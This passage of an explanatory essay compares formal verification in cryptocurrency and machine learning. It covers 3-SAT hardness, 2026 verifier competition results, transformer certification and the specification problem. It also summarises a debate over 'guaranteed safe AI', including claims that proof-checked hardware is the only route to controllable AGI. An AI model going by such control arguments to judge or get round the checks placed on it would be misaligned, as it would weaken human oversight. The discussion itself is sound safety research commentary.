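outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per clause counts the failures. The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output to detect them. The expression $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and for every other problem in NP.

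Some researchers went further and assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that Lean checked, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Lower bounds for network verification that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, though they may still be true. The NP-completeness proof did not use the hypothesis and still stands. The refutation also does not give verifiers a practical method, because no one knows whether 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, and translating a network into 3-SAT takes many variables for each number the network computes.

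NP-completeness alone does not adequately explain the contrast with cryptocurrency. Constraints on 256-bit numbers can also encode 3-SAT, yet people still verify contracts because the questions they ask in practice are seldom the hardest ones. The competition described by Ladner and colleagues includes networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 instances. The theorem means that no tool is likely to be fast on every network, but only test results can show how tools perform on networks that people actually train.

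### What verifiers could settle in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, is the best source for this. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before, one of which withdrew. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Each tool ran on a rented cloud machine with at most one graphics processor, and the time limits were mostly seconds or minutes per question. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

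α,β-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That percentage flatters the field, because nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, and the winner settled every one of those. On the rest it settled 91%. Even this is not the chance of success on a network picked at random, since the people who propose benchmarks choose questions that are neither hopeless nor, in several cases, too easy. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

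| Benchmark | Weights per network | Questions | α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 (100%) |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 186 | 186 (100%) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 (61.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 (88.5%) |
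| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 (100%) |

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. When little changes at the input, most units stay decided, however many there are. The transformer questions were harder partly because the organisers of that benchmark had removed every picture that a basic bounding method could settle. But they had also made the networks unusually shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and had replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The transformers still account for 77 of the 209 questions that the winner failed to settle.

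On a set of networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any property. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions and left nine open. More time helps, but it does not resolve every question. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers that he had trained to make proofs easier, and it still timed out on 2,994.

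The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it nearly matched a tool based on years of research. It reuses many published techniques from that research, but its success suggests that a shortage of programmers is not what keeps verification confined to small networks.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, mostly because of a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT, which gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, reported that it had proved all 200 properties in the transformer benchmark, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark can hardly test that claim, because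 its designers had filtered out pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably lose no points.

These tools are large, unverified programs, and most output a verdict without a proof that a small kernel could recheck. Ladner and colleagues mention requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, a "verified" network has a weaker guarantee than a theorem that Lean has checked.

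### Real numbers and rounded ones

The reasoning about $x$ and $\alpha$ above used exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0 because the first addition rounds away the 1. The same sum rearranged as $1+(10^8-10^8)$ gives 1. A unit in a network may add thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders, so the same weights can define slightly different functions on different machines. Machine learning has nothing like Ethereum's requirement that every computer get the same result, because a small difference in a score rarely matters.

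A score that lies almost exactly on the boundary matters in verification, which is why VNN-COMP revised its rules for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted an input that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, even though the property did not cover that input. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and shows that any tool that claimed a proof was wrong. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but no other tool loses any. The organisers call this a compromise, because the reference program also rounds.

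Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, widens its ranges to cover rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding errors are also usually tiny, so a proof with a comfortable margin will normally still hold. Rounding weakens the guarantee and adds to the trusted base, but it does not explain why verifiers leave so many questions unanswered.

### Transformers

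Current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and its attention layers let each token draw on information from the others. For each token, the layer computes scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ that measure how relevant each of the $K$ tokens is to it. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

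$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_K}}$$

The layer then uses these weights to average the tokens' information. The scores are awkward for a verifier because each comes from multiplying two sets of numbers that both depend on the input, so unknowns multiply each other, as in Uniswap's pricing. The weights are awkward too, because every score appears in the denominator, so a change to one token shifts the weights of all the others.

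*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this exactly. Given a range for each score, it finds the smallest possible value of $c_1a_1+\dots+c_Ka_K$, where the numbers $c_j$ describe how the rest of the network uses each token. As any one score increases with the others fixed, the total either only rises or only falls, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. That leaves $2^K$ combinations, still far too many to check, but the paper proves that only $K+1$ of them matter. If the tokens are sorted by increasing $c_j$, the minimum always comes from setting the first few scores high and the rest low. For 128 tokens, the verifier checks 129 candidates instead of about $3\times10^{38}$.

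They also proved that no method that knows only the separate score ranges can produce a tighter bound. They then tested their method on single-block transformers that sort small pictures of clothing into ten types. When every pixel could change by up to 0.02, the share of test pictures with a proved correct answer rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. The network got 70.8% of the unaltered pictures right, so most of its correct answers remained unproved even with an exact softmax step. One reason, as in the absolute-value example, is that the ranges treat the scores as independent, although they all come from the same picture.

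Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For 20 of 50 inputs, they certified that small changes to the lists of numbers representing the input tokens would not change the model's choice of next token. The number rose to 45 when they compared the chosen token only with the 19 next most likely ones. The result for the full vocabulary was lower because they used a cruder bound for the other 50,000 or so tokens.

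This result covers only very small changes, at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token by the team's own calibration. No other text lies that close, so the certificate does not cover changing even one word. It is also not strictly a proof. To get past the first layer, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and has to bound the error. The team had a formula for a guaranteed bound, but for the reported results they used a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of two. They found no counterexamples in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that none exist.

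Computing time also rises steeply. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, checking which token one attention layer focuses on took about 45 minutes for each input of only eight tokens. The method certified 41% of cases, but a search for counterexamples found none in 91%, so many of the uncertified cases probably reflect loose bounds rather than real failures.

GPT-2 is small by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025, roughly 8,000 times as many as the GPT-2 that Zhang and colleagues studied and 13 million times as many as the larger transformer in the VNN-COMP benchmark. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that the guarantees available for large language models apply to things such as a filter around the model, a statistical average over prompts, or a log of its actions, rather than to the network's own worst-case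 behaviour.

### More than size

Size is not the only obstacle to verifying a network, so faster hardware and better bounds may not be enough. VGG-16 already shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that rewrites a network as one that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units. The rewrite doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 questions in this benchmark, while a simple baseline tool settled only 43% of them. The difficulty of verification therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function, and training does not select for representations that are easy to reason about.

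Programmers do select for this, if only because they have to understand their own code. The token contract in the earlier example has a variable called `balance` and a function that moves tokens from one balance to another. Its author had a reason to believe the total would never change, and the proof is that reason written out in full. When the reason is wrong, as in the tidied version that let Alice create tokens, the failed proof points to the faulty line.

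A trained network comes with no such reasons. To treat a twenty-layer network as two modules of ten layers, a verifier would need a statement about the numbers that pass from the first half to the second. The first half must guarantee this statement, and the statement must be strong enough to prove the property of the second half. For a contract, the statement is an invariant or a condition on a function, and a programmer can usually supply it. Nobody wrote one for the network's tenth layer, so the tool has to use the ranges or linear bounds it can compute, which lose a little more information at each layer. Little of the proof can be reused after a change, either. Diem's engineers could edit one module and recheck it in seconds, whereas retraining a network can alter every weight and therefore every bound.

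Designers sometimes give up a system's natural division into parts to suit the verification tools. One VNN-COMP benchmark is based on a database component in which one network chooses which of several others should handle a request. Verifiers could not easily deal with that choice, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace them all.

Trained networks may contain meaningful parts, and mechanistic interpretability tries to find them and work out what they do. A common method is to train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the first. The stand-in rewrites a layer's numbers as a short list of active features, each with a label such as "workplace culture". If the stand-in were faithful to the original, its features might serve as the names and modules that the weights lack.

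Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification tools to test this. For a given sentence, they built a set of inputs covering every way of replacing its words with synonyms. They bounded how far the stand-in's output could differ from that of the layer it replaces. For GPT-2 they obtained guaranteed bounds at every layer, but the gap grew so much in the later layers that they doubted the features still meant anything. The differences they found by direct search also grew, so the looseness of the verifier does not explain this.

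Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its guaranteed gap by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest whichever synonyms were used. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing a single word with one changes its predicted next token for 21% of sentences. The results also cover only one layer at a time. The tools could not carry the set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new set at each layer from the values they had observed there. A proof about the full network would have to connect the layers, which would require the intermediate statements that nobody has yet been able to write.

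## The specification explanation: whether anyone can say what correct means

On the specification explanation, faster verifiers would not remove the main obstacle to verifying machine-learning models, because someone would still have to write down formally what correct means. This is easy for a token, because the rule that the balances add up to the supply uses only numbers that the contract stores. The rule for a pedestrian detector is that it reports a pedestrian whenever the picture shows one. In the standard form, $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$, the conclusion $Q$ is easy to write, because it only requires "pedestrian" to get the highest score. But $P$ has to pick out, from all possible grids of pixel values, the ones that show a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that.

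People often use machine learning because they cannot write such a formula. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the traditional view that machine learning is for problems with example data but no general algorithm. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) adds that if we could define correct recognition mathematically, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". This is nearly right for recognition, since a formula that a computer could evaluate for "shows a pedestrian" would itself be a pedestrian detector. It is less true where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a language model can search for a mathematical proof and Lean can check it, although nobody has a formula for finding proofs.

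Even if a programmer somehow wrote a good pedestrian detector in ordinary code, without a neural network, a verifier would still have no formal definition of a pedestrian to check it against.

### What researchers specify instead

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that researchers verify into three groups. Geometric properties, mainly local robustness, depend only on distances between lists of numbers. Hyper-properties, as they use the term, must hold for any input, not just near known examples. One is global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to get similar outputs. Domain-specific properties depend on what the numbers mean, as in the ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft directly ahead. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software could write nine such properties for the original benchmark because the network's five inputs are measurements such as distance,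 angle and speed, so "directly ahead" is a range of angles. Even these properties do not rule out a collision between two aircraft, because that would require a model of how aircraft and pilots respond to the advice.

Global robustness is an example of a reasonable-sounding specification that goes wrong. Suppose an image classifier's label must never change when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale. Any picture can be turned into any other in 255 such steps, and no step may change the label, so a classifier that meets this specification must give every picture the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a repair called confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change near the boundary between two labels. This repair makes the property harder to state and verify.

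Most research has concentrated on local robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, explains that it is often impractical or impossible to specify what a network should do, while local robustness remains well defined. Even work on object detection has this focus. One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses a scaled-down version of the detector YOLO, which turns a small picture into 21,125 numbers encoding the positions, labels and confidence scores of possible objects. The benchmark's properties concern how those numbers respond to small changes in the picture and do not require the network to find an object that is there.

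*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attempts to verify a property closer to what people want. Its example is a rule that the network always predicts a right turn if the camera image indicates one. Designers have to express this rule to a standard verifier as ranges for individual inputs and outputs, so they have to decide which input ranges count as an image that indicates a right turn.

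### Robust and wrong

The formula for local robustness compares a network's output for an altered picture with its output for the original picture, not with the correct answer. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every picture therefore satisfies the formula around any picture, and a verifier could prove this immediately because no change to the pixels alters the output.

If a person has labelled the original picture, a verifier can use that label instead. The proof then guarantees the right answer for this picture and for every slightly altered version, provided the alterations are too small to change what the picture shows. But this guarantee covers very little. When a camera moves slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white line may go from dark to light, which is a far bigger change than robustness proofs typically allow, so even the next frame from a moving car will usually fall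 outside the proof.

A specification should cover the data manifold, which Cordeiro and colleagues define as the inputs the network will actually encounter. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and there is no reason to require any particular answer for them. Street scenes are a tiny fraction of the possible grids, but in most cases nobody can define that fraction precisely. The usual substitute is to draw a small region around each picture in the training data. This leaves out everything between the regions, and the data may contain hundreds of millions of pictures, each of which needs its own region.

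*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a simple task, steering a robot car along a track made of Lego road plates. The team took 385 photographs of the track and trained a network with about 234,000 weights to find the centre of the path in a picture 112 pixels wide. Several verifiers could not handle the network's design. Another calculated that if every pixel in a sample picture could change by up to 0.001, the network might place the centre anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107, almost the full width. Some of that range may come from loose bounds rather than from the network, but even tight bounds would have covered only pictures very close to the ones the team had already taken. The researchers concluded that this kind of verification gives no real guarantees for unseen data.

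### From things to numbers

Cordeiro and colleagues call the other difficulty the embedding gap. People want guarantees about things such as cars and switches, but networks receive lists of numbers. In their simplest example, an input can be "Yes" or "No", which the system encodes as 1 and 0. A verifier could check each value separately, but 20 such inputs would create about a million combinations. The common shortcut is to allow every value between 0 and 1. A proof over this larger set still covers "Yes" and "No", but the proof may fail because of how the network behaves at a value such as 0.97, which represents neither answer.

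A complete proof has to cross this gap in both directions. Let $e$ be the function that turns things into the network's inputs, $f$ the network, $u$ the function that turns its outputs back into answers, and $s$ the program that uses those answers. The argument then has the form

$$\Xi(f)\;\Rightarrow\;\Phi(u\circ f\circ e)\;\Rightarrow\;\Psi\big(s(u\circ f\circ e)\big)$$

Here $\Xi$ is a property of the network alone, $\Phi$ is a property of the network together with its translations, and $\Psi$ is the desired property of the whole program. Network verifiers establish only $\Xi(f)$, and someone has to prove the two implications separately.

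Translating things into numbers is manageable when the inputs are measurements. If a network receives speed in units of 100 km/h, "faster than 50 km/h" becomes $x > 0.5$. A specification language called Vehicle lets users write down $e$ and $u$ and then translates such properties automatically. For a pedestrian detector, though, the translation would have to describe how any person in any street, in any clothes, weather and light, turns into pixel values, and a better language cannot supply that description.

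Better languages do fix other problems. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the standard format for network properties, had no formal semantics, and that a one-line robustness property for a single small picture took a couple of thousand lines. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the format a more rigorous foundation, but it still depends on ONNX, the standard file format for the networks themselves, which has no formal semantics. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked, ONNX's documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. With enough work, researchers could give ONNX a formal semantics, as they did for Ethereum's virtual machine. That would make robustness claims more precise, but it would not extend them to properties other than robustness.

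### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even when they cannot define correct object detection. For example, the rule might be that the car must stop before it reaches any obstacle. A car moving at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is about 12 metres at 50 km/h if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. This rule needs no definition of a pedestrian. But a proof that the car obeys it has to assume that the camera and the network will detect the obstacle in time, which brings back the problem of defining correct detection.

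Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for making such assumptions explicit. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss serious failures that an adversary later finds.

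Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that mathematical proof is the only route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people can control. They want secure hardware to check that an action complies with formal rules before carrying it out, an arrangement they describe as a generalisation of smart contracts. They expect most systems deployed this way not to be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Humans would remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they considered writing the code and the proof to be the hard steps.

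In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, another critic, observes that engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their guarantee covered faults in the code, not the landing itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by framework co-author Nora Ammann, quotes Dickson's objections and replies to both critics.

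Ammann's main answer is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Bound propagation works the same way, and in both cases a very wide range proves nothing useful. If the model allows pedestrians to do anything, one may step out a metre in front of the car, so no moving car can be proved safe. The designers therefore have to assume that pedestrians will not do this, even though some will.

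Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's own unreliability in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 37% with an error rate $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand, but 99.9% with one in a million. The calculation is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on $\epsilon$, which has to come from observing the world rather than from the proof. Those observations are hardest to make in the new and unusual situations that worry people most.

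They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and outsiders can challenge an explicit assumption more easily than a hidden one, but it can still be false. Another argument is that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing because an attacker needs to predict only what one plan will do, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

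### DNA synthesis as a test case

Machines that make DNA to order are useful in research, but a terrorist could use one to make a deadly virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines would operate only with a proof of safety, and that the AI systems designing the molecules would use only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds answered that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does.

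The strength of this objection depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version in which an AI agent would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. That verification requires a model of how molecular structures cause disease, so the objection applies in full.

For viruses, Ammann proposes the narrower question of whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. A model would calculate how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a person. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of safety. Ammann concedes that the modelling is too hard for current technology. The question also covers less than "safe for humans", because it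 leaves out bacteria that carry a toxin gene and viruses that destroy crops.

Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, gives a different answer. He and Tegmark were not proposing that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list $W$ of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else:

$$\text{the machine makes } s \;\Rightarrow\; s\in W$$

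This specification is hard to reconcile with the phrase "provably safe for humans", but engineers can write it. A smart contract that pays only approved addresses has a rule of the same form. The board still has to use ordinary scientific judgement about the biology to compile the list. The proof would still be valuable, since it could stop an attacker from using the machine to make something the board had never approved. It would also need to cover the machine's hardware, which an attacker might tamper with.

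A list of forbidden sequences would take less work to compile, but it would be much easier to evade. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. DNA can usually encode each building block of a protein in several ways, so an enormous number of sequences produce the same protein. A rule that banned only the exact sequence of a known virus would allow nearly all of the others. Banning everything that works like the virus would again require the biological model.

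Omohundro's more general reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep the underlying physics simple enough to rely on. This argument holds for a synthesis machine with an approved list, because its designers decide what it may do and what information it uses. It does not extend to microbes or city streets, which nobody designed to be easy to model.

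The two sides agree more on this than their titles suggest. Ammann recommends the framework for fields that science understands well, such as the control of electrical grids, but does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues had already given a chatbot as an example of a hard case. Whether its advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

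Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary. This is a strong objection to the claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, but a much weaker one to building verified grid controllers or synthesis machines, which would be worth having even if most of the risk from AI remained.

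### The same problem in cryptocurrency

Some smart contracts also depend on the outside world, and they contain no learned components at all, so they offer a way to test the specification explanation. Suppose a contract lends dollars against tokens, up to 80% of their value. If $d$ is the debt, $q$ the number of tokens deposited and $p$ their price, each new loan must satisfy

$$d \le 0.8\,q\,p$$

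A contract can read only what is on the blockchain, so it takes $p$ from a price feed, a service that posts market prices there. Suppose the feed reports a price of \$100 for a token that really sells for \$40. A borrower deposits ten tokens, borrows \$800 and never repays it, leaving the lender with collateral worth \$400. A proof that the contract follows its rule would still be valid, because the contract did follow it.

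The lender wanted $p$ to be the real price, but no formula about the contract's stored data can express this. The real price is not obvious either, since exchanges may quote different prices and a large sale would lower the price while it was happening. This is the embedding gap again, because the contract receives only a number and the property is about the market that number is supposed to describe.

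Developers can specify a substitute for the true price, such as the median of seven reports, which is the fourth when they are in order of size. It is easy to prove that if at most three reporters lie, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, because moving it outside would take at least four false reports. The proof cannot establish that at least four reporters are honest, or that nobody has manipulated the market they are looking at. Consensus proofs depend on a similar assumption about how many participants misbehave.

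Human intentions also make correctness hard to specify. A contract can verify that a payment carries a valid signature, but a thief with a stolen key can produce one, and so can an owner whom a fraudster has deceived. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but the owner wants to keep out everyone without permission, including people who have stolen a password. Similarly, an insurance contract can calculate the payment for a ruined harvest exactly, but someone has to report whether the harvest was ruined.

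Ordinary code therefore has the same specification problem as a pedestrian detector when its purpose depends on things outside the computer. A network can avoid much of the problem when its rules concern a few well-defined measurements, as the ACAS Xu properties do. This suggests that specifications are hard when they have to describe an open world, whether the system is code or learned weights. Cryptocurrency has an advantage because much of what it deals with exists only as records on a blockchain. A token balance is the number that the contract stores, whereas a pedestrian is more than a pattern of pixels. Tegmark and Omohundro list securing the blockchain among well-specified problems, which they contrast with requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct".

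However, the difficulty of specifying correct behavior does not explain every failure to verify a network. Every question in the 2026 verification competition had an exact specification, yet the winning tool left some unsettled, including many about very small transformers.

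## The cultural explanation: money, training and habits

Even with an exact specification and a capable tool, formal verification needs people who know how to use them and someone with a reason to pay for the work. According to the cultural explanation, cryptocurrency attracted those people and provided that reason, while machine learning rewarded other work. The strongest version of this explanation also accounts for some of the technical differences. Meta's engineers designed Move for verification because its programs would hold money. Machine-learning researchers chose their designs for accuracy, and few people rewarded them for building networks that a verifier could analyze.

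### What a bug costs

Anyone who finds a bug in a smart contract may be able to profit from it with a single transaction. The contract's code and the balances it controls are public, so an attacker can copy them and test the theft on their own computer first. The stolen money goes to an unnamed account, and no bank can cancel the transfer. Bitcoin Magazine's *Goodbye Bugs?* (2017) gives two early examples. In 2016 a hacker took $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run as a smart contract, and in 2017 bugs in the Parity wallet caused losses of $180 million.

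Transfers can sometimes be reversed. After the DAO theft, most of Ethereum's users switched to software that returned the money to the investors, but a minority refused, and the currency split in two. Users never agreed to do the same for the Parity losses.

Attackers can also deliberately trigger bugs that would rarely occur by chance. Random transfers would almost never trigger the bug in the earlier token example, because it appears only when an account sends tokens to itself. But once Alice has read the code, she can send tokens to herself and trigger the bug every time.

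Repairs are also difficult, and even a quick one may come after a theft. Nova DasSarma, then a systems architect at the AI company Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that Ethereum's protocols are hard to modify because it would be impossible to make everyone on a distributed network update their software. A contract's own code normally can't be changed once it is on the blockchain. Developers can design a contract to pass its work to code they can replace, but users then have to trust whoever controls the replacement.

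Chip makers had a similar reason to adopt formal verification, since nobody can rewire a chip after it is sold. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million, and Intel afterwards used proofs much more for arithmetic circuits. Its engineers had little in common with the founders of cryptocurrencies, which suggests that costly, irreparable mistakes can create demand for proofs in very different professions.

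### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a contract holds an amount $V$. Let $p$ be the chance that an attacker exploits a bug that testing and auditing missed, and let $r$ be the share of that risk that a proof would remove. If a thief would take everything, a proof that costs $C$ is worth buying when

$$p\,r\,V > C$$

Andreas Zeller, a professor of software engineering, told Bitcoin Magazine that a full proof would cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose $C$ is \$300,000 and, for illustration, $p$ is 2% and $r$ is one half. For a contract that holds \$50 million, the proof avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × \$50 million = \$500,000, so it is worth buying. The proof breaks even for a contract that holds \$30 million. For a contract that holds \$5 million, the expected saving is only \$50,000, and the owners would do better to buy a cheaper, ordinary audit.

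Now suppose a shop uses a neural network to recommend products. Again with invented figures, the network makes 10 million recommendations a year, 3% of them are bad, and each bad one costs five cents in lost sales, for a total loss of \$15,000. If retraining lowers the error rate to 2%, the shop saves \$5,000. A proof that the network is right about one particular customer saves at most five cents, so the shop has no reason to pay for proofs, however good the tools are.

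Makers of self-driving cars, by contrast, have a strong incentive to buy proofs, because one missed pedestrian can mean a death, a lawsuit and a recall. If incentives were enough, they would have bought proofs about their pedestrian detectors long ago. Their difficulty is with $C$. Incentives help to explain who buys proofs only where proofs are available. The proof about Ethereum's deposit contract took seven person-weeks of work, but no amount of money can currently buy a proof that a large vision network recognises pedestrians.

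### Languages, firms and grants

Some cryptocurrency founders cared about formal verification from the start. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Tezos's developers wrote it in the programming language OCaml, and Cardano's chose Haskell, so that protocol changes would be easier to verify. Both projects also worked on contract languages that would make verification easier.

OCaml and Haskell are functional languages, which build programs mainly out of functions in the mathematical sense. In many other languages, a function can change a variable elsewhere in the program, so two identical calls may give different results, and $f(3)-f(3)$ need not be 0. An ordinary Haskell function always gives the same result for the same input, so a proof can replace equals with equals, as in school algebra. OCaml does let functions change variables elsewhere, but it has close ties to verification. The proof assistant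 Rocq is written in OCaml and can translate verified programs into OCaml or Haskell.

These choices made proofs easier, but verification did not require them. Ethereum grew much larger than Tezos or Cardano using Solidity, a language not designed for proof, and its developers still took up verification. So the founders' taste for mathematics probably mattered less than the money at stake.

That money supported an industry. Certora sells a verification tool, and Runtime Verification, whose staff verified the deposit contract, sells its engineers' expertise. Nethermind is also paid to write proofs, and it admits in *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* that its view is "not disinterested". But it concedes that for most software a proof costs more than the uncertainty it removes.

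The largest commitment here is the Ethereum Foundation's $20 million project to verify the cryptography behind its zero-knowledge systems. The foundation justifies the budget by noting that Ethereum secures hundreds of billions of dollars. The budget is one ten-thousandth of even $200 billion. Such grants also pay for work that no single contract's owner would fund. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how, as part of the project, their team at Runtime Verification proved properties of cryptographic code written in Rust. The team relied on libraries of definitions that other teams can also use.

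### Averages and retraining

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a network by its average accuracy on test data, which are examples not used in training. In a test of 10,000 pictures, one more mistake lowers the accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. But a single counterexample refutes a claim that a program is correct for every input.

George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, says in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems should fail about once in a billion times. A 3 percent error rate is 30 million times that rate.

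Testing cannot realistically close such a gap. If a system fails with probability $q$ on each independent test, the chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

A tester needs about three billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate $q$ is no more than one in a billion, because a system with $q=10^{-9}$ would have a 5% chance of passing them all. At the same confidence level, a perfect score on 10,000 pictures supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That claim also assumes that future pictures resemble the test pictures and that nobody chooses them to cause mistakes.

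When a network makes too many errors, developers normally collect more examples, including examples of the failures, and train it again. This is often sensible, because a company that runs a network on its own computers can replace it overnight, and the new version will probably be better on average. But a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones, so a team that frequently retrains has less reason to pay for proofs.

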